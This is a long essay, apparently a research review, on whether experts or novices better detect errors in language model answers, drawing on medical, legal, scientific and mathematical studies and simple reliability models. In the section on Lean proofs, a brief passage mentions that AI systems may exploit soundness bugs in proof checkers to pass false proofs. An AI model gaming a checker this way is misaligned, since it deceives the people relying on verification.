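The same distinction matters much more when people ask about abuse by a partner who uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to spy on them. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), experts assessed four language models' answers to such questions. They found 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacking critical safety warnings.

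Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 survivors of such abuse. Some found the answers far too long or hard to follow, and some objected that the advice ignored the danger of escalation. A survivor may well know better than a security specialist how an abuser will react. But one model repeatedly answered questions about spyware by recommending a VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic, and people need technical knowledge to see that this does nothing about spyware already on the phone. The survey measured whether survivors could act on the answers, so it doesn't show how often they noticed errors like that one.

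### Wrong advice that many people reject

The best evidence that non-experts can detect errors comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, ten with accurate answers and five with inaccurate ones. People trusted the inaccurate answers 2.0 points less on a seven-point scale, a large difference. However, trust varied widely among the five inaccurate answers.

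| Complaint | Judged the wrong answer inaccurate | Neutral | Judged it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

The wrong answer about heartburn was to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous". Readers can reject that without medical training because it is so sweeping. The wrong answer about the headache was that it came from eye strain or dehydration and that the user should rest and drink water. That would be reasonable advice for many headaches, and readers will object only if they know that disturbed vision can be a sign of something worse.

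The survey probably made errors easier to catch than they are in everyday use. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers, and mistakes made on request may be cruder than those in a model's ordinary answers. They also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review.

The order of the scenarios, which was the same for everyone, also helped. In the numbering, each wrong answer comes directly after an accurate answer to the same complaint. For instance, before judging the wrong answer about chest pain, people had read one that warned of a possible heart attack and told the user to call emergency services. With that help, 42% rejected the wrong answer.

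The survey didn't compare experts with novices. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not differ significantly from others in their trust. But Denecke and Gabarron did not ask about medical training, so some of those who rejected the wrong answers may have been nurses.

### Distrust of answers that were right

Low ratings for a chatbot do not necessarily mean that users have detected its errors. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer patients' messages from 4,257 records of written consultations between cancer patients and oncologists in China (*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*). Twenty cancer patients rated the chatbot's and the physicians' replies without knowing which was which. When the message asked for a decision about treatment, the raters found 93% of the physicians' replies at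 least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of the chatbot's.

A panel of oncologists rated 98% of the physicians' replies and 97% of the chatbot's as fully accurate. The patients gave low trust ratings to 933 of the chatbot's 1,893 replies about treatment decisions, but the oncologists found errors in only 59 of the 1,893. So at least 874 of the 933 replies the patients distrusted (94%) were fully accurate.

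For messages that asked only for an explanation, such as of a symptom or a scan, the oncologists found errors in 7.6% of the chatbot's replies and 5.0% of the physicians', a wider gap than for treatment decisions. The patients trusted the two about equally on these messages, but they trusted the chatbot less on treatment decisions, where its errors were rarer.

The patients were probably reacting to something other than errors. They also rated the chatbot's replies about decisions as less complete and much less empathetic. Many of the physicians already knew the patient who was writing, but the chatbot had only the message and the details supplied with it. Patients can have good reason not to rely on a medically accurate reply if it ignores their treatment history.

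Mistaken rejections were also common in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron. On average, 58% of people judged a wrong answer inaccurate, and 14% judged a right answer inaccurate. If the same people read 100 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, they would reject about six wrong answers and 12 right ones. They would think the chatbot was right 82% of the time, rather than 90%, even though they missed four of its ten errors.

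### What makes an error noticeable

People are much more likely to catch an error if it is visible in the text. After the main task, Ma and colleagues asked their 20 participants to find faults in another analysis without using AI. More than half raised most of the faults stated openly in the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out everyone who didn't use the software it was about. But nobody, including the data scientists, noticed a fault that required comparing the text with the numbers. The correlations were close to zero, one of them −0.005, but the text explained what a negative correlation would mean.

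Seeing a better answer to the same question can help readers spot a wrong one, because they can compare the two. The people who rejected wrong medical advice had just seen good advice, whereas the readers recruited by Shekar and colleagues judged one reply per question. But when two answers disagree, the reader still has to decide which one is wrong. The cancer patients had a physician's reply to every message and still trusted the chatbot's more error-prone explanations just as much.

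Denecke and Gabarron included answers in confident and tentative wording, but the wording made little difference to how confident the chatbot sounded to readers. In both styles, the five wrong answers scored between 3.9 and 4.3 out of seven for sounding confident, and the ten accurate ones scored between 4.8 and 5.8. Readers may have rated answers as more confident when they already believed them.

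In their comments, participants said that words such as "probably" and "maybe" made them trust an answer less. Yet the most widely accepted wrong answer, the one about the headache, began with "It's probably just". This is weak evidence about the effect of hedging, because the answers differed in content as well as tone, and Denecke and Gabarron did not check that readers could tell the two styles apart. But it suggests that hedging won't stop readers from accepting a plausible mistake.

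### Whether people look things up

These detection rates could rise if people checked answers against other sources. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Of everyone surveyed, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

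A quarter of those who answered the question about checking said they compared the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or by opening the pages the AI cited. A few asked a second AI tool or a human expert. People checked because they had caught mistakes before, because the task was important, or because an error would embarrass them in front of a client. Those who didn't check said the task was trivial, they trusted the tool, or checking would use up the time they were trying to save. These answers are self-reported, and people may check less than they say.

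One respondent checked every answer except those on familiar subjects, where they trusted themselves to spot a mistake. If many people do this, novices will look things up more often than experts and catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss. The view that novices miss errors experts notice would then overstate the gap between the two groups.

Another 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this could lead people to skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot. Checking only suspicious answers can also raise a user's opinion of the model. The neighbour in the earlier example doubted five of 100 answers, two of them wrong, and so perceived a reliability of 95%. If the neighbour looks up only those five and finds that three are right, perceived reliability rises to 98%, although the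 true figure is still 90% and eight errors remain unnoticed.

Thorough checking takes time, and novices may gain less from that time than someone who knows the subject and can go straight to the doubtful step. In the data task, participants who ended with a good understanding of their work had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others. One designer spent the whole session asking the agent conceptual questions, finished with almost nothing built, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

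### Whether experience makes people more careful

Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed had become warier after finding errors, while others had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews an evaluation by Shao and colleagues of 386 sessions in which professionals worked with AI agents. Less skilled workers' trust in the agents rose more after use than more skilled workers' did. Riva and colleagues suggest that trust may grow fastest where it is least justified, but note that nobody has tested this.

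The less skilled workers may also have been right to trust the agent more after seeing it work. Those in the bottom quarter for skill outperformed the agent alone in only 27% of comparisons, compared with 74% for those in the top quarter. Shao and colleagues estimated skill from these same results, so it isn't the same thing as domain expertise.

Non-experts can detect some errors. Many reject advice that conflicts with common knowledge, and they can object to answers that don't fit their own circumstances. They are much worse at detecting errors in an answer that looks complete and sensible, when finding the error means tracing a result back to its source or knowing a fact that the answer leaves out. Experts often miss those errors too, so a low detection rate among non-experts doesn't by itself show a large gap between the groups.

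## How well experts check answers in different fields

When an expert rates a language model lower than a novice does, the expert's rating is likely to be closer to the truth if the expert catches more errors without rejecting more right answers. But experts also miss errors, as four of them did with label leakage in the task set by Ma and colleagues, and they sometimes object to right answers. How often they do either depends partly on what they can check an answer against, which differs a great deal between fields.

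### Three doctors, 70 questions about drugs

The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany answers questions about medicines, mostly from hospital doctors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) put 70 of the questions the centre received in 2023 to ChatGPT 3.5. Three doctors then checked each reply from ChatGPT, and each original reply from the centre's physicians, for factual errors.

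| Evaluator | Experience | Chatbot replies judged to contain an error | Physicians' replies judged to contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 32 (45.7%) | 4 (5.7%) |
| Advanced | 4 years | 23 (32.9%) | 5 (7.1%) |
| Expert | 23 years | 39 (55.7%) | 12 (17.1%) |

The expert reported the most errors in the chatbot's replies, followed by the doctor with one year's experience and then the doctor with four. There was only one evaluator at each level, and three doctors with identical experience might have differed just as much, so the results don't show that doctors get worse at spotting errors and then better.

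The raters also disagreed about which replies were wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Here it was 0.486, and Krichevsky and colleagues treated anything below 0.667 as insufficient. The counts alone imply that the expert found errors in at least 16 chatbot replies that the advanced doctor accepted. In each of those replies, either the advanced doctor missed an error or the expert raised a false alarm, and without an independent answer key nobody can tell how many there were of each.

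The expert found errors in a larger share of replies than the beginner did, by 10 percentage points for the chatbot's replies and 11 for the physicians'. So the expert seems to have been stricter in general, rather than especially good at finding the chatbot's errors. Part of the difference may come from how the evaluators defined an error, because they sometimes counted omissions. A doctor who counts omissions will report more errors than one who doesn't, even if both notice the same things. A separate reviewer picked out the three most serious faults in the physicians' replies, and all three were omissions, such as not mentioning that a combination of drugs increased the risk of bleeding.

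The chatbot's worst mistakes were less open to dispute. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and it described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

Although the three doctors counted different numbers of errors, each preferred the physicians' reply to at least 68 of the 70 questions. They gave the chatbot's information a median score of 2 out of 5 and the physicians' a 5. However, they recognised all but one of the chatbot's replies as AI-written, and all three co-wrote the study, so prejudice may have lowered the chatbot's scores. The model is also long out of date, so its error rate doesn't show how often current chatbots make mistakes.

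Even an expert who catches every error may save little time by using a draft that contains many. Krichevsky and colleagues report that staff typically took 30 minutes to two hours to write a reply, while ChatGPT took a few seconds. But they warn that finding and correcting a draft's errors could sometimes take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

### A fair overall rating from poor checking

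Researchers can measure detection more directly if they plant the errors themselves. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience to watch 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The raters scored each video on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

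On average, the raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the 80 correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An error counted as caught only if the rater gave it 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement, so a rater who had doubts and gave it a 3 was counted as missing it. A looser definition would have produced more catches but also more false alarms.

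These raters knew about teaching, though not necessarily about each subject. Dong and colleagues left out any planted error that people could spot only with knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% mostly reflects how well people check a judgement against evidence they have just seen. One video also contained an unplanted error that did take outside knowledge to spot. The narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI judge flagged the error, so an expert who disagrees with a model can be wrong.

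Now suppose that experts check a chatbot's answers with the same detection and false alarm rates, and that a fifth of the answers are wrong. This is an illustration, not something that Dong and colleagues tested. Out of 100 answers, the experts would reject about 9 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones:

perceived reliability = 1 − [0.20 × 0.44 + 0.80 × 0.10] ≈ 0.83

The experts' overall rating would be roughly accurate even though they were poor at telling which answers to trust. They would report that the chatbot was right 83% of the time, close to the true 80%, but they would have accepted 11 wrong answers, and only about half of the answers they rejected would be wrong.

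It would also be fair only for a model of roughly that quality. The formula for perceived reliability can be rearranged as

perceived reliability = (1 − f) − e(d − f)

so a rater's opinion falls by d − f for every point that the error rate rises. A perfect checker has a d − f of 1. For these experts it is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34, which means that they would notice only about a third of any change in the model's accuracy. The table compares them with the novice from the earlier example, who notices one wrong answer in ten and never rejects a right one.

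| Share of answers that are wrong | True reliability | Reliability the experts perceive | Reliability the novice perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 76% | 96% |
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 88% | 99.5% |

The experts overrate the worst model and underrate the best one. The novice's rating of the best model is closer to the truth, although the experts catch more than four times as many of its errors. About four in five of the experts' objections to that model would be mistaken. An expert's lower rating is therefore most believable when the model makes many errors or when false alarms are rare in the field.

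### Checking an answer against its source

Scholars usually check an answer against its source, and few people are better prepared to do that than the person who wrote the source. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten NASA scientists to write 12 questions each about three of their own papers. The scientists, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience, then thought aloud as they read a language model's answers.

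All ten scientists found answers that misinterpreted a paper, and eight found wrong details in answers that were broadly right. One asked what a diffractive optic is. The model's reply sounded well informed, but it listed reflection, refraction and absorption among the ways such optics change light, when they work by diffraction. The same scientist asked how these optics are made, and the model described their properties and uses instead. Almost everything in that second reply was true. A reader who knew nothing about optics might have noticed that it didn't answer the question, but probably wouldn't have noticed the error in the first reply.

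The scientists did much worse with references. Only one of the ten set out to check whether the citations were correct. Scientists also found bad citations by luck, as when one noticed mistakes in their own name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then gave the scientists a checklist of error types that the researchers had drawn up earlier with other experts. According to the paper's table, eight scientists found invented citation details with the checklist, but the text lists only five.

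The scientists knew the subject, since the answers were about papers they had written. They hadn't thought to check the references, perhaps because they didn't know that language models invent them, or because checking is tedious. Anyone with a search engine can find out whether a cited article exists, so a novice with a checklist might well catch more invented references than an expert without one.

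Checking mostly lowered the scientists' opinion of the answers, and the checklist gave them further reasons to mark answers down. Everyone used the checklist on a second look, so some of the later discoveries may have come from the extra time rather than the list. Checking occasionally raised their opinion. One scientist concluded that an unexpected answer might be partly due to how they had worded the question, and was pleased that the model responded that it couldn't read the figures instead of making up numbers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't collect ratings before and after checking, so the size of these shifts is unknown. They used Mixtral, a small and now old model. A current one would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, but the scientists' habit of skipping the references may be slower to change.

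### Facts the client never mentioned

Lawyers check sources as well, but they first have to work out which ones apply. An answer can be right in one state and wrong in another, and a precedent may not cover the client's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, about someone who had shouted "I resign" at their manager and walked out. Its reply began with the assumption that the user was in California. A user in Texas can see that assumption and correct it, but other gaps are harder for a layperson to notice.

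For the audit, Escher and colleagues collected 65 court cases about people who had given legal advice without a licence. They turned each case into a conversation with three requests for help and ran the conversations on 23 models. Four attorneys who specialised in immigration, foreclosure or personal injury each commented on ten of the transcripts.

These attorneys were more concerned about facts the chatbots never asked for than about invented precedents, which lawyers often complain about. A personal injury attorney noted that two chatbots did not ask a user about neurological injuries after a car accident. In the attorney's experience, clients tend to mention broken bones and leave out problems that seem less serious to them.

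Chatbots' answers were also based on the user's own view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop the forced sale of their house, several chatbots suggested legal steps to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney objected that a lawyer must first understand the homeowner's finances and find out whether a delay would help, for instance by giving the owner time to sell the house privately for more money. This criticism also applied to recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026.

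An attorney can't find this kind of failure by looking up statutes and precedents, because each suggested step may be legal. The attorney has to know which question a competent lawyer would have asked. The formula for perceived reliability also fits such answers poorly, because it requires every answer to be either right or wrong. Advice to file for bankruptcy could be right for one homeowner and disastrous for another who typed the same words.

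The models also made plainer mistakes. One model's advice was to submit documents that don't exist. Another's was to threaten to file a complaint with the state's insurance department, which an attorney warned might count as extortion. In immigration cases, some advice described the law accurately but left out how risky it had become to contact the authorities. An expert can catch that omission only by following current practice, which may have changed since the model was trained.

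The attorneys' comments were mostly harsh, although they approved when chatbots encouraged people to seek help and listed places to find it. Nobody recorded the attorneys' opinions beforehand, so it is unclear how far checking lowered them. The audit's design may also have encouraged criticism, because the attorneys were judging a possible competitor and read each transcript next to labels that marked where the chatbot had crossed into practising law. Unlike the doctors in Hannover, they also had no human answers for comparison, and a hurried consultation with a real lawyer might have contained some of the same omissions.

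### What a passed test is worth

Programmers can check a model's code by running it as well as by reading it. A test gives a program an input and compares the output with the correct one. For example, a shop's checkout code should charge $40 for a $50 coat with a 20% discount. If it charges $30, a novice can see the error as easily as an expert.

A failed test lowers confidence in a program, and a passed one should raise it by an amount that depends on how many faulty programs the tests would catch. Suppose a fifth of the programs a model writes are faulty, and a set of tests catches 70% of the faulty ones and never fails a good one. Out of 100 programs, 14 fail and 86 pass, and 80 of the 86 are good, so a user's confidence in a program that passes should rise from 80% to 93%. If the tests catch only 20% of the faulty programs, it should rise only to 83%. Programmers' actual confidence may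 change by more or less than this.

Domain expertise still matters, because someone has to choose the tests. A novice may not think to try two discounts at once, or a refund on a discounted coat. The model can write the tests too, but they may omit the same cases as its program. When all the tests pass, an expert can better judge than a novice how strongly that suggests the program is correct.

Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Engineers can go further by proving that a program has a certain property for every possible input. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses this method for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the website of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, engineers write a working model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties about it. They then give the same inputs to the model and the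 real product and compare the results, because the proof is about the model and the real product might behave differently.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Until recently, mathematicians checked nearly all proofs by reading them, and experience made them suspicious. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that every year people claim to have proved this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that almost all of them are wrong. Experts therefore had good reason to doubt any new attempt before reading it.

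On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He posted a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, and the proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. One day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

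They could do this so quickly because the proof is *formal*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A fairly simple program can do the checking, since it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A layperson who runs the program on a large enough computer will get the same result as a number theorist.

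The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things:

1. **The statement means what it should.** Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement in Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people reported that it did. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 of its modules without an error.
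3. **It proves that statement and not another one.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the statement in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them took less than 28 minutes.

Repeating the checks guards against faults in the checkers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, mentions that Lean had a *soundness bug*, a fault that could let it accept a false proof, and that AI systems may exploit such faults. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland ran the checks with help from Claude Code, a product of the company whose model found the proof. This would be a concern if nobody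 else had repeated the checks.

Experts had good reason to doubt a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but checking led the Lean and Mathlib communities to declare "full confidence" in this one within a day. Hardwig thought that when people rely on each other for a belief, someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence. But no single person has read all the evidence for this proof, and experts and laypeople both rely on the checkers.

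Some mathematicians now wait for a computer to check their proofs before making them public. In September 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Tristan Buckmaster had released three results about equations for fluid flow, all with proofs checked in Lean, but had held back another because its check hadn't finished. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers this way.

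Proof checkers such as Lean can't detect whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The new statement is trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept a short proof of it without any warning. Experts are still needed to catch such mistakes, but they have to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, rather than 17 million lines.

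Similar mismatches have already occurred. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of which came with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 theorems for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. Still, a layperson who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily conclude that a computer had checked the main result, while an expert would know to compare that result with the theorem in the code.

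The code is valuable where it does match, because people can miss small slips when they only read. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, over a sign error.

A certified proof can still disappoint a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true. Even the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the new ideas in the Riemann proof. Two experts could therefore both be certain that an answer is correct but rate its usefulness very differently.

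### Judging research that nobody has done yet

No program can check whether a research proposal or a short story is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how much experts agree when they have only their own judgement. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

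Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the preferences of one pair of researchers with the scores of the other pair, so that partners giving in to each other would not raise the figure. The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, and afterwards they agreed on 68% of the preferences about which they felt strongly confident. When Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points, 92 pairs of proposals remained, with an estimated agreement of 77%. For 50 of these, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

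The experts' 77% agreement with the labels comes from cases selected to be clear, and they would probably disagree with the labels more often on ordinary pairs of proposals. If two such experts rated a model's proposal differently, there would be no quick way to find out which was right.

The same problem affects judgements about the models. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with about half for a coin toss. But the labels record which proposal the researchers preferred, not which research would have turned out better, so the model could have been right in some cases where it didn't match them. Without an answer key, nobody can calculate an error rate for the model or a detection rate for the experts.

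Discussion helped partly because it exposed simple mistakes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal. More time might expose others. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. But other disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and somebody may have to do the research to settle those.

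## The view that partial knowledge makes a model most useful

The people best at catching a model's errors often gain the least from its correct answers, because they already know them. A housing lawyer can see at once whether a chatbot has given the right notice period for ending a tenancy, but rarely needs to ask.

Someone who has never rented may not know that the notice period can depend on the type of tenancy, so they ask the model a vague question, get a general answer and can't tell whether it applies to them. A tenant who has read the lease and moved house once before doesn't know the notice period either, but knows that the lease has a break clause, mentions it in the question, and gets suspicious if the answer ignores it. Even a wrong answer may be some use to this tenant, who can object to the part that doesn't fit and ask again.

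According to the partial-knowledge view, a model is most useful to someone like a tenant who knows a little about the law. The tenant knows enough to ask questions, doubt the answers and follow up, but not enough to manage alone. If that is right, a lawyer might rate even a perfect answer lower than the tenant does because the lawyer didn't need it, so missed errors would not explain the whole gap in ratings.

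### Who argues for it

People who hold half of this view are easier to find than people who hold all of it. The blogger Simian Words, who could recognise the word "confers" but not recall it, argued from this kind of partial knowledge.

Other writers focus on what novices lack. Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, compares a model to a talented junior employee who is missing years of context. Such a junior can help brainstorm and carry out fully specified work, but most of a senior person's job lies between those two stages. Novices often don't realise how much work that is. Without constant coaching, the junior may think a finished project went well when the result is unusable because it doesn't solve the problem.

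An article from FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, similarly predicts that AI will help most with drafting patents where attorneys know enough to steer it, question its output and notice what it has left out. But the article doesn't say how much knowledge is enough, and it concludes that AI amplifies expertise.

These arguments explain why a model should become more useful as a novice learns more, but not why it should become less useful after that. Skycak's comparison suggests the opposite, since the person who coaches a junior is usually senior. One reason it might become less useful is that experts have little room to improve. Someone who already gets 90% of questions right can gain at most 10 percentage points in accuracy. But experts may still value the time a model saves them, for example by writing a letter they could easily have written themselves.

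### Curiosity about half-known things

Psychologists have found a peak of this kind in curiosity. George Loewenstein, in *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), argued that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Noticing a gap takes some knowledge. Someone who knows the capitals of three American states will probably think of themselves as knowing three capitals, while someone who knows 47 will think about the three they don't know.

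Kang and colleagues tested this with trivia questions in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009). Students guessed each answer, then rated how confident they were and how curious they were to know the answer. Curiosity peaked at around 50% confidence and was low when students had no idea or were nearly certain. In further experiments, people gave up more tokens or waiting time to see the answers they were curious about, and remembered those answers better more than a week later.

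This suggests that people with partial knowledge may ask a chatbot more follow-up questions and get more out of the replies. However, Kang and colleagues compared questions rather than people. Experts also have questions they can partly answer, though these are harder, so a specialist asking about a problem at the edge of the field may be just as curious as the tenant.

Wanting an answer also doesn't make people better at judging it. When students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues felt unsure about a question, the model persuaded them about as often with a false answer as with a true one. A model may therefore be able to mislead people easily on the questions they most want answered.

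### A worked example

Whether the real gain peaks in the middle depends on how much help each user needs, how many errors they miss and how much those errors cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, a wrong answer that the user rejects is worth nothing, and a wrong answer that the user accepts costs L points. The model is right 80% of the time, and nobody rejects a right answer. The three users have the same detection rates as in the earlier example, where they perceived reliabilities of 98%, 88% and 82%. Let p be the share of questions that a user would get right alone, and let a failure alone be worth nothing. Then, per question,

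real gain = 100(1 − e) − L·e(1 − d) − 100p

perceived gain = 100(1 − e·d) − 100p

Out of 100 answers from the model, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The intermediate user catches 12 of the wrong ones and accepts the other eight. If each unnoticed error loses 400 points, this user scores 80 × 100 − 8 × 400 = 4,800 points, or 48 per question. Without the model, the same user would have averaged 30, so the real gain is 18 points per question.

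| User | Detection rate | Success alone | Real gain, L = 400 | Real gain, L = 100 | Perceived gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 5% | 3 | 57 | 93 |
| Intermediate | 60% | 30% | 18 | 42 | 58 |
| Expert | 90% | 90% | −18 | −12 | −8 |

When an unnoticed error loses the user 400 points, the intermediate user gains most, as the view predicts. When it loses 100, the novice gains most, because the novice's greater need for help outweighs the extra errors. The two gain equally at L = 250, so with these numbers the intermediate user gains most only if an unnoticed error does more than two and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for questions about a drug dose or a notice period, but not for one about a white sauce. If an error loses more than about 417 points, the novice would be better off without the model, and above 625 so would the intermediate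 user.

Errors that users never notice don't lower the gain they perceive. That perceived gain must also fall as expertise rises, because people who know more catch more errors and need less help. Ratings can therefore fall steadily from novice to expert even if people with partial knowledge benefit most, so the lack of a peak in the middle wouldn't refute the view, though a peak would support it. Ratings could still peak there if people also reward a model for satisfying their curiosity.

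The novice's perceived gain is 101 points higher than the expert's. Missed errors account for 16 of those points, and the other 85 come from the difference in how well each user would have done alone. That difference could explain most of the gap between experts' and novices' ratings if people compare a model with their own unaided work, but none of it if they rate only the answer. Which they do may depend on the wording of the question. People are more likely to think about what they could have done alone when asked "How much did this help you?" than when asked "How good is this answer?"

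### What moves the peak

The example uses invented numbers, and its assumptions matter as much as those numbers. The next table keeps the penalty for an unnoticed error at 400 points and changes one other thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 18 | −18 |
| Users who reject an answer try the question themselves | 3 | 22 | −2 |
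| Users ask the model only when stuck | 8 | 34 | 7 |
| The model is right 95% of the time | 72 | 57 | 3 |

Most of the expert's loss comes from the odd assumption that someone who rejects the model's answer then gives up. If experts fall back on their own knowledge, they lose about 2 points instead of 18. They can avoid the loss by using the model only for the 10% of questions they can't answer alone. Those questions are probably harder for the model too, but an expert who catches 90% of its errors would still gain if it answered more than about 29% of the questions correctly. Experts also have to recognize which questions they need help with, and they will miss some because they wrongly think they can answer them.

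The peak disappears when the model is more accurate, even if errors are harmful. If the model is right 95% of the time, an unnoticed error has to lose the user more than 1,000 points before the intermediate user gains more than the novice. The partial-knowledge view should therefore become less true as models improve, except on questions where mistakes are very harmful or models remain unreliable.

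The example also assumes that everyone gets equally good answers, which leaves out the claim that novices can't frame a question. Suppose that vague questions lower the model's accuracy to 60% for novices and leave it at 80% for the others. Then the novice's real gain falls from 57 to 19 even when an error loses only 100 points, and the intermediate user's 42 is again the highest. So if novices get much worse answers, intermediate users can gain the most even without a large penalty for errors.

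On the other hand, novices may do worse without a model than the example assumes, because some will guess or follow a bad web page. If a novice working alone would act on a wrong answer one time in five, and each mistake loses 400 points, they would average −75 points per question, 83 fewer than with the model. Many people with a medical or legal question can't easily ask a professional, so a fair test has to compare using the model with what they would otherwise have done.

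### Students who studied with ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) measured both prior knowledge and gains. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and tested what they knew about machine learning and language models. The students then spent at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. They then took an exam and could bring one page of notes.

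The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the exam and the other group 48%. The benefit of ChatGPT did not differ detectably between students with high and low grades, or between those who knew more and less at the start. It was larger for students with more of what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the skill of writing prompts and of filtering, checking and refining the replies.

Yet the students who knew least at the start showed no clear extra benefit from ChatGPT. This is compatible with the finding on prior knowledge, because that test (p = 0.2) didn't find a clear trend but didn't rule one out either. Without ChatGPT, the students with the lowest starting scores improved most, whereas with it, students at every level improved by more similar amounts. The extra benefit of ChatGPT therefore seems to have been near zero for the least knowledgeable and larger for those who knew more,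 although Anand and Idan describe this pattern as exploratory.

Among the least knowledgeable students, those skilled with AI gained much more from ChatGPT than the rest, so a small average benefit for the group can hide large benefits for some students.

Another result suggests that novices struggled to know what to ask. Anand and Idan gave some novices in the ChatGPT group a list of essential topics in a sensible order. These students averaged 45%, and novices with only ChatGPT averaged 38%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The list seemed to help most for students with the least skill in using AI. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

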